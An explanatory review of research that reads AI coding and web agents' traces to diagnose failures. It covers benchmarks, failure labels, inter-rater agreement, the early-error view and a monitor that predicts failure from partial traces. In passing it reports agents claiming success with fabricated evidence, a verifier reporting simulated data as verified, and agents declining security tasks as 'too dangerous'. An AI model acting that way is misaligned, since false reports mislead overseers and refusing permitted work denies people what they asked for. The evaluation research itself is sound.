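# What the step-by-step records of AI agents show about why they fail at software and web tasks

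## What a trace records and how the benchmarks score a run

An AI agent is a computer system in which a language model works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as a command line or a web browser. Researchers test agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an automatic check at the end of each. Software tasks typically involve fixing a bug in a program, and web tasks involve finding or changing something on a website. Each attempt, or run, produces an outcome score, which is the check's pass or fail result. It also produces a trace, which is an ordered record of the instructions, the agent's written thoughts where the software logged them, its actions, and the environment's responses. Papers also call a trace a trajectory, log or transcript.

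Reading traces to learn why agents fail is a new practice. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) observed in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, a guide led by the UK AI Security Institute, that much of the know-how was still in blog posts and internal evaluation reports.

### The agent loop

A language model only produces text. The scaffold is the software around it that supplies prompts and tools and calls the model repeatedly. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes this process as a loop. At each step the model writes a completion, which often includes a chain of reasoning and usually triggers a tool call, such as a shell command, a web search or a file edit. The tool acts on the environment, which might be a copy of a code repository or a browser open on a shop's website, and the new state or error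 message goes into the model's next input. The loop continues until the agent submits its work or reaches a limit on steps, time or cost, which can take anywhere from a handful of calls to thousands. An evaluation harness is the infrastructure that hosts the environment, tracks the model calls and handles the grading.

Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) built SWE-agent, an early scaffold of this kind for software repair. At every step the model had to write a thought and a command, and the scaffold ran the command and returned the output. A checker discarded any edit that broke a file's syntax, and the agent had to try again. On a set of 300 tasks, GPT-4 Turbo solved 18% with this interface and 11% with a plain Linux shell.

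Here is an invented trace. A user of a calendar program has reported that events running past midnight have a negative duration when exported. The agent has the bug report, the code and a shell.

| Step | Thought | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The bug is about durations. Find where the code computes them. | Search the source folder for "duration" | Matches in `event.py` and `export.py` |
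| 2 | The user was exporting, so the fault should be in the export code. | Open `export.py` | A function that subtracts the start hour from the end hour |
| 3 | Reproduce the bug before changing anything. | Run a script that exports an event from 23:00 to 01:00 | Duration: -22:00 |
| 4 | A negative number means the event crossed midnight. Add 24 hours. | Edit `export.py` | File saved |
| 5 | Check the repair. | Run the script again | Duration: 2:00 |
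| 6 | The bug is gone. | Submit the change | Run ends |

The harness now runs tests that the agent never saw. One exports an overnight event and passes. Another calls a duration function in `event.py` that has the same fault the export code had. The function returns -22 hours, so the test fails and the run counts as a failure.

Real traces are longer and messier than this, and they have gaps. Depending on the model and the set-up, the reasoning may be missing or only summarized. Kirgis and colleagues warn that it can be hard to reconstruct exactly what the agent saw, because its instructions come from the benchmark, the scaffold and the model's provider. A trace can also include output that the model no longer had. SWE-agent gave the model only the last five results in full and collapsed each older one to a single line. Someone reading the complete output of step 3 may therefore wonder why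 the agent ignored it at step 12, when the model had only one line of it left.

### Four benchmarks and their checks

SWE-bench consists of real bug reports and feature requests from GitHub, the site where many open-source projects keep their code. The original set has 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects. Each task has a reference patch, the human-written code change that fixed the bug in the real project. The agent gets the report and the code from before the fix, and must write its own patch. The harness applies the agent's patch and runs the project's unit tests, small programs that each check one piece of behaviour.

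SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that OpenAI released in August 2024 after human experts had reviewed each one. Vals AI, an independent testing company, runs a leaderboard called *SWE-bench Verified* that lists 455 of the 500 tasks as taking less than an hour. On 1 September 2026 the best agent on that leaderboard, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in a minimal scaffold with a shell as its only tool, solved 97.0% of the tasks, which leaves 15 failures to study. Vals AI has stopped running new models on the benchmark because scores have saturated. OpenAI had already stopped using it in February, citing contamination, which means that material from the tasks had entered the data used to train models (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026).

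*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025), from the data company Scale AI, is intended as a harder successor. It has 1,865 tasks from 41 projects, 731 of them public, and the average reference patch changes 107 lines across four files. Human writers expanded each bug report into a problem statement with a list of requirements. Where necessary, they also gave the class and function names that the tests expect, because a correct patch with a different function name would otherwise fail. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* leaderboard lists two conditions for a pass. The "fail-to-pass" tests, which fail on the original code, must now succeed, to confirm that the patch does the job. The "pass-to-pass" tests, which succeeded before, must still succeed, in case the patch has broken something else.

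In Deng and colleagues' September 2025 evaluation, the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, solved 43.6% of the public tasks. By June 2026 Claude Mythos 5 had reached 80.3%, according to Anthropic documentation cited by R&D World (2026). The highest score on Scale's board is 61.5%, but the board doesn't include the newest models. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports a rise from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but better models account for only part of it. The 23.3% matches an early result for GPT-5, which now scores 41.8% on Scale's board. Scale Labs notes that some results come from runs with a cost cap and 50 turns, and others from runs with no cost cap and 250 turns. This probably explains most of the gap between GPT-5's two scores. OpenAI also judged about 30% of the tasks to be broken.

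Terminal-Bench covers a wider range of command-line work, from configuring systems to training models. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) lists four parts of a task: a written instruction, a container (an isolated, reproducible computer environment), a test suite and a worked solution. The tests inspect the container's final state, as Snorkel AI explains on its copy of the leaderboard, so how the agent got there does not affect the score. In one example from Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* page, the agent must train a text classifier on Yelp reviews. The saved model must be smaller than 150 megabytes and at least 62% accurate on reviews that the agent never sees. An agent that fails any test gets no credit for the task.

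On the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, the best result in late November 2026 was 91.4%, by Claude Fable 5.1, according to Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 2.1 Benchmark* board. Version 4.0 has 66 harder tasks, and Kimi K3.1 Pro led with 67.2% on Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* board. For version 4.0, the maintainers repaired 19 tasks, removed eight, and gave every task a limit of eight hours. With that limit, frontier models rarely or never ran out of time. Version 4.1 keeps the same 66 tasks and changes only the checks, so the same trace could fail under version 4.0 and pass under 4.1.

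Scores on Terminal-Bench also depend on the scaffold, but not consistently. On the benchmark's own leaderboard for version 2.1, GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% in OpenAI's Codex scaffold and 78.2% in Terminus 2, the benchmark's standard scaffold. Vals AI ran the same model and got the reverse order, with 57.3% in Codex and 76.4% in Terminus 2. Scores and traces therefore reflect the whole set-up, not just the model.

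WebArena is the main web benchmark of the four. Its 812 tasks run on self-hosted sites that include a shop, a forum, a code-hosting service and a map. Self-hosting has an advantage over the live web, according to Steel.dev's *WebArena* page, because every task begins from a controlled state. If a task asks a question, the benchmark compares the agent's answer with a stored string. If it requires a change, such as to an order or a forum post, the benchmark checks the state of the page or site afterwards. Both kinds of check can give the wrong result. *WebArena Verified* audited all 812 tasks and replaced substring matching, which passes any answer containing the expected text, with comparisons that allow for the answer's type and format. For tasks that change a site, it checks the site's underlying data.

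Steel.dev lists a result of 71.6% for OpAgent, which combines Google's Gemini 3 Pro with a second model that locates items on the screen. That is barely above the 71.2% that Wizwand's *Autonomous Web Navigation on WebArena 812 tasks* listed as the best result in January 2026. Gemini 3 Pro dates from November 2025, so a newer model might well do better. Agents have more room to improve on *WebArena-Pro*, a 2026 benchmark of 300 tasks across 20 web applications. The best agent its makers tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, completed 37.0% of the tasks within 50 steps.

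Developers are already moving away from all four benchmarks. The results table on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, for a model released in November 2026, includes none of them, though it includes an offshoot of Terminal-Bench for scientific work. Most trace studies used models from 2025 or early 2026, so their failure counts come from agents that failed much more often than current ones do. The remaining failures may not occur in the same proportions.

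### From a score to a cause

The calendar run failed, and it would have received the same score if the agent had deleted the whole repository or the scaffold had crashed on the first command. Kirgis and colleagues' central complaint about outcome scores is that reducing a run to a single bit discards the actions, tool calls and reasoning that produced the result. A low score may come from a model that cannot do the work or from a scaffold that lacks a necessary tool. Passes are no easier to interpret, since the agent may have understood the bug or may have copied the repair from the project's version history. Running more tasks makes the success rate more precise but doesn't show why any run failed.

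To find causes, researchers label each failed run with a category such as "edited the wrong file" or "ran out of time". The most direct way is for people to read the traces closely. Dubois and colleagues advise starting this way, with a sample that deliberately includes runs close to a limit and runs that succeeded suspiciously fast. In their worked example, agents had done unexpectedly badly on a set of computer-security puzzles. In several of the low-scoring runs, the agent had declined a key step as "too dangerous" or stopped halfway, which someone looking only at the scores could have mistaken for a lack of skill.

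Close reading is slow, however. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Opus 5 used over a million tokens (the word fragments that models process) per task. Researchers therefore also use fixed rules, small programs that search traces for a pattern. Rules work well for standard error messages such as "command not found", but badly where the wording varies. When Dubois and colleagues searched for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", they caught a few refusals and missed others that the models had phrased differently.

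An LLM judge, a language model that reads the trace and picks a label, can handle varied wording and process thousands of runs. Dubois and colleagues found that it was better at detecting explicit signs than subtle ones, and they recommend that people check a share of its labels. They also suggest giving the judge an "other" category so that it doesn't force new kinds of failure into existing categories.

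Researchers can also compare the run with a reference solution. In software this can be almost automatic, because a program can list which files the agent edited and which the reference patch changed. For longer tasks, Dubois and colleagues describe asking a model to find where the agent departed from the known solution. But most bugs have more than one good fix, so a departure from the reference is not necessarily a mistake.

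Whichever method they choose, researchers need to know whether a second reader would have given the same labels. Raw agreement is a poor guide, because two readers who labelled at random would still agree some of the time. The usual correction is Cohen's kappa:

k = (observed agreement - chance agreement) / (1 - chance agreement)

Suppose two readers sort 100 failed runs into "wrong file" and "wrong repair". Anna puts 60 under "wrong file" and Ben puts 70 there. They agree on 70 runs, 50 as "wrong file" and 20 as "wrong repair", so observed agreement is 0.70. If each had kept those proportions but labelled at random, they would have agreed on "wrong file" for 42% of runs (0.6 × 0.7) and on "wrong repair" for 12% (0.4 × 0.3), so chance agreement is 0.54. Kappa is then (0.70 - 0.54) / (1 - 0.54), or about 0.35. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.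 Correcting for chance matters most when one label dominates. If both readers put 90% of runs under the same label, they would agree on 82% by chance, and an observed agreement of 82% would give a kappa of 0. A high kappa doesn't show that the labels are correct, since both readers can make the same mistake.

Anna and Ben could read every line of the calendar trace and still disagree about why the agent failed. One explanation is that it lacked the ability to trace a symptom to the other code that shared the fault. Another is that it had this ability but made an early error when it chose `export.py` at step 2, and every later step, including its own check, relied on that choice. A third is that the test was faulty, because the agent fixed what the user had reported and failed on a function not mentioned in the bug report.

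## The view that failed runs show which abilities agents lack

The reason for sorting failed runs into types is that each type identifies something to improve, and the number of runs in it suggests how much the improvement might help. Suppose the calendar agent failed because it could not trace a symptom to other code with the same fault. A developer can learn little from one such run, but if 40 of an agent's 100 failures have that cause, it is probably worth training the model on bugs that occur in two places. The types can also help developers tell whether the model or the scaffold is at fault, since wrong patches suggest a weak model and trouble with the editing tool may suggest a poor scaffold.

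### The SWE-agent analysis

An early example is Yang and colleagues' study of SWE-agent. They sorted 248 runs in which GPT-4 Turbo had failed to fix a bug into nine categories, based on behaviour they had seen in traces. Three concern the search for the fault: the agent could not reproduce the bug, never opened the right file, or opened it but didn't find the place to edit. Two concern the repair. An "incorrect implementation" changes a reasonable part of the code without fixing the problem, and an "overly specific implementation" may fix the reported case but not the general one. The remaining categories are running out of budget, giving up too early, getting stuck in a series of failed edits, and "other".

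The authors labelled 15 of the runs by hand. GPT-4o then read every trace, together with the agent's patch and the reference patch, and chose one category for each run. It agreed with the authors on 13 of the 15 runs (87%). With so few runs, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 62% to 96%.

GPT-4o labelled 52.0% of the failures as incorrect or overly specific implementations and 23.4% as repeated failed edits. The rest fell into six other categories.

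The failed edits are the best argument for this kind of work, because diagnosing them led to a fix. An edit attempt had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but after one failure the chance fell to 57.2%. Yang and colleagues had noticed agents repeatedly editing the same broken snippet, and they added the syntax checker to stop it. Removing the checker lowered the score on the 300 tasks from 18.0% to 15.0%. The checker only partly solved the problem, since the 23.4% figure comes from runs that had it.

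Researchers can also use diagnoses of failed runs to train agents. In *Hindsight Hint Distillation*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave a hint-writing model the agent's actions from a failed run and the correct answer, and had it write a short hint about what the agent had overlooked. The agent tried the task again with the hint, and the researchers trained it on the runs that succeeded. Tested without hints, one agent rose from 43.0% to 51.2% on SWE-bench Verified, against 45.8% for the best competing method. Another agent had a smaller lead, at 42.0% against 40.0%. Each hint described a single run without assigning the failure to a category, so the result is better evidence for the value of diagnosing failures than for the value of categorizing them.

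### SWE-Bench Pro and SWE-EVO

Deng and colleagues applied the sorting method to six models on SWE-Bench Pro. They drew up categories by hand, partly from a random sample of traces. A program then discarded the solved tasks and kept the last 20 turns of each failed run. They chose 20 because the labels matched human judgements better than with 10 or 40 turns, but they don't report how closely they matched. GPT-5 received these turns with definitions of the categories, wrote a paragraph of reasoning, and picked one label. Deng and colleagues cite the 87% from SWE-agent to support using a judge, but that judge was different and used different categories.

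Their table separates runs in which the agent submitted a patch from runs in which it didn't. The version below uses their counts to combine the two groups, and shows each label as a percentage of a model's failed runs. "Context" means the run grew too long for the model to take in.

| Model | Tasks solved | Wrong solution | Syntax error | Wrong file | Tool use | Context | Stuck in loop | Other labels |
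|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 25.9% | 11 | 8 | 2 | 70 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 37 | 23 | 4 | 18 | 7 | 1 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.6% | 11 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 32 | 19 | 29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.5% | 19 | 30 | 2 | 39 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 4.9% | 33 | 26 | 8 | 28 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3.4% | 12 | 23 | 9 | 42 | 1 | 10 | 3 |

The mix of failures clearly differs between models. Half of Sonnet 4's failures were context problems or loops, while GPT-4o had neither. Deng and colleagues conclude that the top models are strong agents that struggle to solve complex tasks, while weaker models struggle with syntax, formatting and tools. Opus 4.1 and Qwen3 32B fit this account, but GPT-5 and GPT-4o do not. GPT-5 had the highest score of the six models and by far the most trouble with tools. GPT-4o solved less than a quarter as many tasks as Opus 4.1, yet its mix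 of failures was similar.

GPT-5's result may be due more to the spending limit than to trouble with tools. For this analysis, Deng and colleagues stopped every run at 50 turns or $2, and GPT-5 never submitted a patch in 73% of its failed runs. Their table has only three labels for such runs: tool use, context and loop. None of these fits an agent that was still making progress when it reached the limit, whereas SWE-agent's categories included "ran out of budget". In the main evaluation, which had no $2 cap, GPT-5 solved about 116 more tasks. At least some of the 380 runs labelled as tool trouble therefore probably failed because the budget was too small.

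The failure counts are also hard to reconcile with the number of tasks. The table lists 789 failed runs for GPT-4o, though there are only 731 public tasks. It lists 689 for Opus 4.1, whose score of 22.7% would leave about 565 failures. Deng and colleagues don't explain the difference, so the percentages are best treated as rough estimates.

*SWE-EVO* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) used a similar method on larger tasks. Each of its 48 tasks gives the agent a project's release notes and asks it to make all the changes between one version and the next, which on average affect 21 files. GPT-5 mini read each failed run and gave it one of seven labels, choosing the most fundamental cause when several applied. It labelled over 60% of GPT-5's failures as "instruction following", meaning that the agent had misread or ignored a requirement. The smaller versions of GPT-5 had more wrong code, problems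 with tools and syntax errors, and older models such as o3 and GPT-4o more often looped or gave up.

This resembles the pattern Deng and colleagues described, in which strong models fail at understanding and weak ones at execution. But the evidence is limited. GPT-5 failed 38 of the 48 tasks in the SWE-agent scaffold, so 60% of its failures is only about 23 runs. Le and colleagues present the labels as qualitative diagnostics and leave comparing them with human labels to future work.

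The two studies also disagree about GPT-5, which both ran in the SWE-agent scaffold. On SWE-Bench Pro, 70% of its failures were labelled as tool use and about 1% as instruction following. On SWE-EVO, it rarely failed because of tools, and instruction following was the main problem. A developer would therefore work on either GPT-5's use of tools or how it reads specifications, depending on which study they had read. The mix of labels evidently depends on much more than the model's abilities, since the tasks, run limits, judges and label definitions all differed, though the published figures aren't enough to tell which difference mattered most.

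### What a single label leaves out

Even the short calendar trace fits several labels. The agent never opened `event.py`, so "failed to find relevant file" applies. It repaired only the export code, so "overly specific implementation" also applies. Under SWE-Bench Pro's categories, a judge could defend "wrong solution", "incorrect file" or "edge case". These labels suggest different remedies, such as better search or more thorough testing. The errors behind them are also connected, because the agent chose one file, repaired only that file, and then checked only that repair. A judge that must pick one label discards the rest of this chain. Asking for the most fundamental cause, as Le and colleagues did, still leaves the judge to decide which error led to which.

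Reading only the last 20 turns makes this worse. In a run of 50 turns, the judge starts at turn 31. If the agent misunderstood the bug report at turn 3, the judge sees only the consequences, such as failing tests, repeated edits or an overfull context. The excerpt may support only labels like "stuck in loop", which describe how the run ended. Judgements based on 20 turns agreed with human judgement better than those based on 40, which is odd because 40 turns contain more evidence. Perhaps GPT-5 handled the longer excerpts badly, or the people were also judging mainly by the ending.

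The most common labels are often the least informative. "Incorrect implementation" means that the agent changed plausible code and the change didn't work, but the failed test had already shown that. The agent may have misunderstood the bug, not known how a library behaves, or made a slip in one line, and each would need a different remedy. "Failed edit recovery" is more useful because it describes something the test result doesn't show. Comparing the agent's patch with the reference patch can divide "incorrect implementation" at least into edits in the wrong place and faulty edits in the right place.

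Someone who favours sorting failed runs could accept all of this and still keep the coarse labels, which separate agents that have trouble operating their tools from agents that operate them well but write wrong code. Developers often need to know this first. Part of the distinction doesn't require a judge, because the log records whether the agent submitted a patch. On SWE-Bench Pro, Opus 4.1 submitted a patch in 74% of its failed runs and GPT-5 in 27%.

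*WorldBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents working in several languages, offers some support for this view from tasks outside software. It assigns each failed run to one of five categories based on the final outcome and the recorded execution. Wrong output was the largest category for the stronger models, while the smallest models most often failed by reaching the step limit, which accounted for up to 43% of failures. Assigning a run to one of these categories is a weaker claim than saying the agent lacks an ability, but it is easier to verify. The categories are most useful for weak agents, whose failures take visibly different forms. When nearly all of an agent's failures are wrong output, the categories give a developer little to act on.

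### Newer failure tables

Several studies from the second half of 2026 no longer rely on one judge to give each failed run one label. *LoLBench* (2026), which tests coding agents on large software systems, divides failures into seven phases and 24 types. Fixed rules detect 18 of the types. An LLM judge that isn't shown the outcome handles the other six, which concern understanding the request and planning the work. A rule match is only grounds for suspicion until further analysis. For example, editing only some of the files in the reference patch is evidence that the agent failed to locate the code.

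Researchers can also create the difficulty deliberately. *SWE-Touch* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents notice when a user changes code during a task. The study ran nine models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5, on 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. When an agent reached the relevant code, the software inserted a small, plausible edit that conflicted with the task and told the agent that the user had made it. The average score fell by 7.7 points. Opus 4.8 lost only 1.8 points, while Qwen3-Coder lost 16.5. Two MiniMax models that had scored within a point of each other lost 13.8 and 9.5 points.

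Comparing each model's scores with and without the difficulty is a much stronger basis for naming a missing ability than a label alone. It also shows how labels can exaggerate the number of failures a difficulty causes. Tan and colleagues found that 63.3% of failed runs still contained the user's conflicting code. But the agents failed about 26% of runs on average without the user's edits and about 34% with them, so some of the agents that kept the conflicting code would probably have failed anyway. The agents also went wrong in different ways. Some missed the change, some deferred to the user's code, and others rewrote it without rechecking the affected behaviour.

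The most recent failure table, from November 2026, is in *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* by Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan. They start from the view that capable models often fail through small missteps, such as repeating a step that has already failed. At Abacus.AI, they trained NVIDIA's Nemotron-3.5 to choose better actions while keeping its written reasoning almost unchanged. They then compared traces from before and after the training on 58 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1. Claude Opus 5.5 judged both successful and failed runs, and could label each with any of nine faults or none.

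Their training method accounts for the rounding of a model's weights at release, which can erase small changes. The middle column shows results from the same training without accounting for rounding. All figures are percentages, and the last row gives scores on the full 89-task benchmark.

| Fault found in the run | Original model | Ordinary training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats a step that failed | 45.4 | 37.6 | 36.8 |
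| Verifies incorrectly or not at all | 29.9 | 32.9 | 27.6 |
| Verifies weakly | 27.0 | 27.7 | 31.0 |
| Loses earlier context | 21.3 | 20.2 | 19.0 |
| Does not stop when it should | 19.0 | 20.8 | 20.7 |
| Acts against its own stated analysis | 14.4 | 13.9 | 13.2 |
| Stops with a requirement unmet | 14.4 | 17.3 | 15.5 |
| Disobeys the specification | 13.2 | 15.0 | 15.5 |
| Drifts to another goal | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
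| None of the nine | 15.5 | 17.9 | 23.0 |
| Tasks solved | 63.3 | 63.5 | 69.1 |

Sandha and colleagues ran each model three times to see how much the figures vary by chance. Of the nine faults, only repetition fell by more than that variation. The score also rose, as the ability view predicts when training reduces a bad habit. But ordinary training reduced repetition almost as much and left the score unchanged, so repeating fewer steps was not enough to solve more tasks.

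About half of the successful runs also had a verification fault, in all three versions of the model. Sandha and colleagues conclude that poor verification is a general tendency of the original model and doesn't explain its failures. Even a fault that appears in half of an agent's failures may not be causing them if it is just as common in the successes. The SWE-agent, SWE-Bench Pro and SWE-EVO analyses could not have made this comparison because they labelled only failed runs.

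No human checked these labels either. Sandha and colleagues had Opus 5.5 judge 20 failed runs a second time without the test results, and it repeated 93% of its decisions. Its decisions were therefore consistent, but it could have made the same mistakes both times.

If a run can have several labels, the judge no longer has to discard faults, but the labels are still unordered. In the calendar run, the choice of file, the narrow repair and the narrow check could each receive a label, but the table would not show that the choice of file led to the other two. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of coding agents that work in a terminal, tries to show such connections with categories that link why a failure occurs to how it unfolds.

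## The view that failure begins with an early error that spreads

According to the early-error view, an agent often fails because it makes one mistake near the start, such as choosing `export.py` in the calendar run, and builds its later steps on it. If so, counting every fault in a failed run would overstate how much a developer has to fix, because most of the faults follow from the first.

*Failure as a Process*, published in July 2026, makes the most detailed case for this view. It covers seven models on Terminal-Bench, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each run in three scaffolds: the lightweight MiniSWE, OpenHands with its wide range of tools, and Terminus 2. The researchers took 71.4% of the traces from the dataset described in *CodeTracer* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) and generated the rest themselves. Together, the 1,184 failed and 610 successful runs contain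 over 63,000 steps. Pass rates ranged from 19% for Gemini in MiniSWE to 45% for GPT-5 in OpenHands.

Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels and listed its evidence. Two people then independently read each failed run in full, checked the draft and decided every label, settling disagreements by discussion. They agreed closely, with kappas from 0.78 to 0.94 depending on the label. But both started from the same draft, so they may have shared its mistakes. Li and colleagues reported a kappa of 0.73 for a similar label. Their annotators worked backwards from the failing test to the earliest decision behind the failure.

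### Three timestamps

For each failed run, the annotators recorded three steps. The decisive error is the one that determined the failure. They chose it after considering the whole run, and it need not be the agent's first error. Lock-in is the step after which they saw no way to recover correctly. The third is the first visible sign of trouble, such as an error message or a failed check. In the calendar run, the decisive error is at step 2, and there is no visible sign because the failing test ran only after the agent had submitted its change.

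The median failed run had 27 steps. The median decisive error came at step 7, and the median lock-in at about step 12. Among runs that had a visible sign, the sign appeared at a median of about step 16.

From these figures, one might expect agents to have had about five steps in which to recover. But the median recovery window, from decisive error to lock-in, was only one step. Both figures can be right, because the difference between two medians is not the median of the differences. Three invented runs show how this happens:

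| Run | Decisive error | Lock-in | Recovery window |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Step 3 | Step 15 | 12 steps |
| B | Step 7 | Step 8 | 1 step |
| C | Step 11 | Step 12 | 1 step |
| Median | Step 7 | Step 12 | 1 step |

The medians of the first two columns are five steps apart, but two of the three runs had a window of a single step.

The window between the decisive error and lock-in varied widely across individual runs. In 39.1% of failed runs, both fell on the same step. Another 17.0% had a window of one or two steps, and 43.9% had three or more. In 239 runs, the window was longer than ten steps. The researchers also report that visible signs typically emerged about ten steps after the decisive error. That figure again comes from comparing two medians, so it doesn't measure the typical delay within a run.

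In one GPT-5 run, the delay was 21 steps. The agent had to build a website inside an existing code repository. At step 2 it ran a command to find the repository and move into it with `cd`, which changes the current folder. The command printed nothing, and the agent assumed it had worked. The search had probably found no repository, in which case the command would have left the agent in the same folder without printing a message. At step 6, where the annotators placed lock-in, the agent tried to set up a branch and began building the site in the wrong folder. (Outside a repository, `git` would normally have printed an error, and it is unclear why it didn't.) The agent kept writing pages and saw no error until step 23, when it tried to add its work to the repository and got the message "not a git repository".

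It is hard to see why this run was beyond recovery at step 6, since even at step 23 the agent could have looked for the repository again and moved the finished pages into it. The researchers call a run unrecoverable only in the sense that they saw no recovery. Taken literally, this would put lock-in at the decisive error in every failed run, because no failed run recovers from its decisive error. The annotators seem instead to have looked for the step after which every action extended the mistake. The recovery window therefore measures how long an agent kept taking actions that might have fixed the run, though recovery may have remained possible for much longer.

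### What caused the decisive errors

The annotators assigned each decisive error one of nine causes, which fall into three groups. They classed 57.9% of the errors as epistemic, meaning that the agent had access to the information it needed but ignored, forgot or misread it. Another 32.8% were errors of competence, where the agent lacked knowledge or couldn't carry out a reasonable plan. The remaining 9.4% came mainly from obstacles in the environment. The most common cause, at 30.7%, was a false premise, meaning an unverified assumption about the task or the environment. Gaps in knowledge (24.0%) and neglected requirements (14.9%) followed. Epistemic errors were the largest group for all 21 combinations of model and scaffold, making up 44% to 80% of the errors in each.

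If these figures are right, missing knowledge or skill explains only about a third of the failures, and developers would gain more by getting agents to check their assumptions. But the boundary between the groups is not sharp, as the researchers' example of a false premise shows. Gemini had to create a shared folder at `/srv/shared` and set access rules for it. It began with `sudo`, a program that runs a command with administrator rights, and got the message `sudo: not found`. The machine didn't have the program, but the agent concluded that it lacked permission to create the folder. It eventually created the folder with its access rules, but put it in the wrong location, under `/root`.

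The trace contained good evidence against this conclusion. The agent's second command was to create `/srv/shared` and, if that succeeded, to use `sudo` to create a user group. The error came from the `sudo` half, so the agent must already have created the folder that it later said it could not create.

This error fits two of the nine causes, "false premise" and "output misreading". It could also be classed as a gap in knowledge about what the message means, which would move it from the epistemic group to competence. The annotators applied the categories consistently, with a kappa of 0.83 for causes, but they could have drawn the boundary elsewhere. It is also unclear whether "false premise" describes anything the agent actually believed.

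Other evidence supports the broader claim that agents often fail to use what they have found. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents, mostly on question-answering tasks. The error typically entered about 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, something in the trace contradicted the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. In one run, a verifying agent noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms it was checking as verified. However, these findings all rely on labels that Claude assigned, and the researchers haven't yet measured its agreement with human annotators.

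Li and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared how agents spent their steps. Ineffective steps made up 22% of the steps in solved runs and 40% in unsolved ones, but the agents' exploration was only slightly less useful in the unsolved runs. Agents in those runs still found relevant information but were worse at turning it into correct changes.

### What agents do after an error

Few agents stopped once a run had locked in. The annotators of *Failure as a Process* recorded the behaviour that took up most of the remaining steps:

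| Main behaviour after lock-in | Share of failed runs | Share of all steps after lock-in | Median steps remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs checks that cannot change the outcome | 28% | 15% | 9 |
| Repairs the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Gives up | 18% | 4% | 2 |
| Repeats the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
| Claims success with fabricated evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |

Agents wasted the most steps when they tried to repair the wrong problem. They noticed that something was wrong, misdiagnosed it, and tried one plausible repair after another. Wang and colleagues saw much the same in their runs. Agents often made a new plan when they got stuck, but they typically changed the next action without correcting the mistaken belief, so they repeated the same loop in a different form.

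Giving an agent more steps may therefore help little. Li and colleagues found that GPT-5 solved 38.7% of its tasks within 10 steps and 47.1% within 40, but no more when allowed 150 or more. The early-error view predicts this plateau, but an agent that lacked the necessary ability would level off too.

Agents fabricated success at some point in 26% of failed runs, including runs where this was not their main behaviour. The fabrication began at or after lock-in in 84% of cases, and the median starting point was lock-in itself. The researchers conclude that fabrication is a response to failure, not its cause. The timing is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because an agent that starts inventing results has usually stopped trying to correct its error, and annotators would have good reason to place lock-in there.

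Successful runs also contained many errors, and in 71% of them the agent recovered from at least one. These recoveries took a median of 5 steps, compared with 12 for failed attempts at recovery. An early error alone therefore doesn't explain a failure, and supporters of the view also have to explain why the agent didn't correct it. The researchers' explanation is that agents in failed runs ignore error signals. Such signals were visible in similar shares of successful and failed runs (74% and 72%), but agents responded to at least one before recovery became impossible in 92% of the successful runs with a signal, compared with 37% of the failed runs.

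That comparison favours the successful runs. They never locked in, so a response at any point counted. In a failed run, only a response before lock-in counted, and the first signal often came after lock-in. This difference in opportunity must explain some of the gap between 92% and 37%, though perhaps not all of it.

Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, found that merely noticing a mistake made little difference to whether an agent solved its task. They studied 2,518 runs on software repair, terminal work and data analysis in biology. A judge read what the agent wrote after its first mistake and recorded whether the agent ever acknowledged going wrong. In software repair, agents solved the task 76% of the time whether or not they had noticed. In terminal work, they solved it 18% of the time when they had noticed and 16%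 when they had not. Rahman and colleagues attribute the higher success rate in software repair to feedback, because a failing test can expose the error and a passing test can confirm the fix.

Recovering from an error is difficult even for agents trained to do it. *ReTerm* (2026) presents one such training method and divides errors on Terminal-Bench 2.0 into five types. The trained agent recovered more often than the original model from every type, but its recovery rate was at most 32% for all types except errors in using tools.

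### Spotting a failure from a partial trace

If decisive errors come early, a monitor that detected them could stop or redirect a run before the agent wasted many steps. *Failure as a Process* tested this by giving Claude Sonnet 4.6 the opening steps of a run, without the outcome, and asking whether failure was already locked in. The test used 2,659 partial traces from 300 failed and 300 successful runs.

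The monitor's precision was 82%, meaning that 82% of its alarms were right. Its recall, the share of locked-in traces it caught, was 18.2% when it was given only the task's name and 28.8% when it was also given the task's main requirements. The requirements helped most when the agent's error was to neglect one of them, raising recall from 3% to 22%. For false premises, recall rose from 15% to 32%. For problems with the environment, which tend to be visible in the agent's own behaviour, it rose only from 38% to 42%.

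The monitor was better at confirming failures than at predicting them, and it flagged at most 8.7% of failures before lock-in. A larger share of its alarms would be false on current agents, because they fail much less often than the runs in this test.

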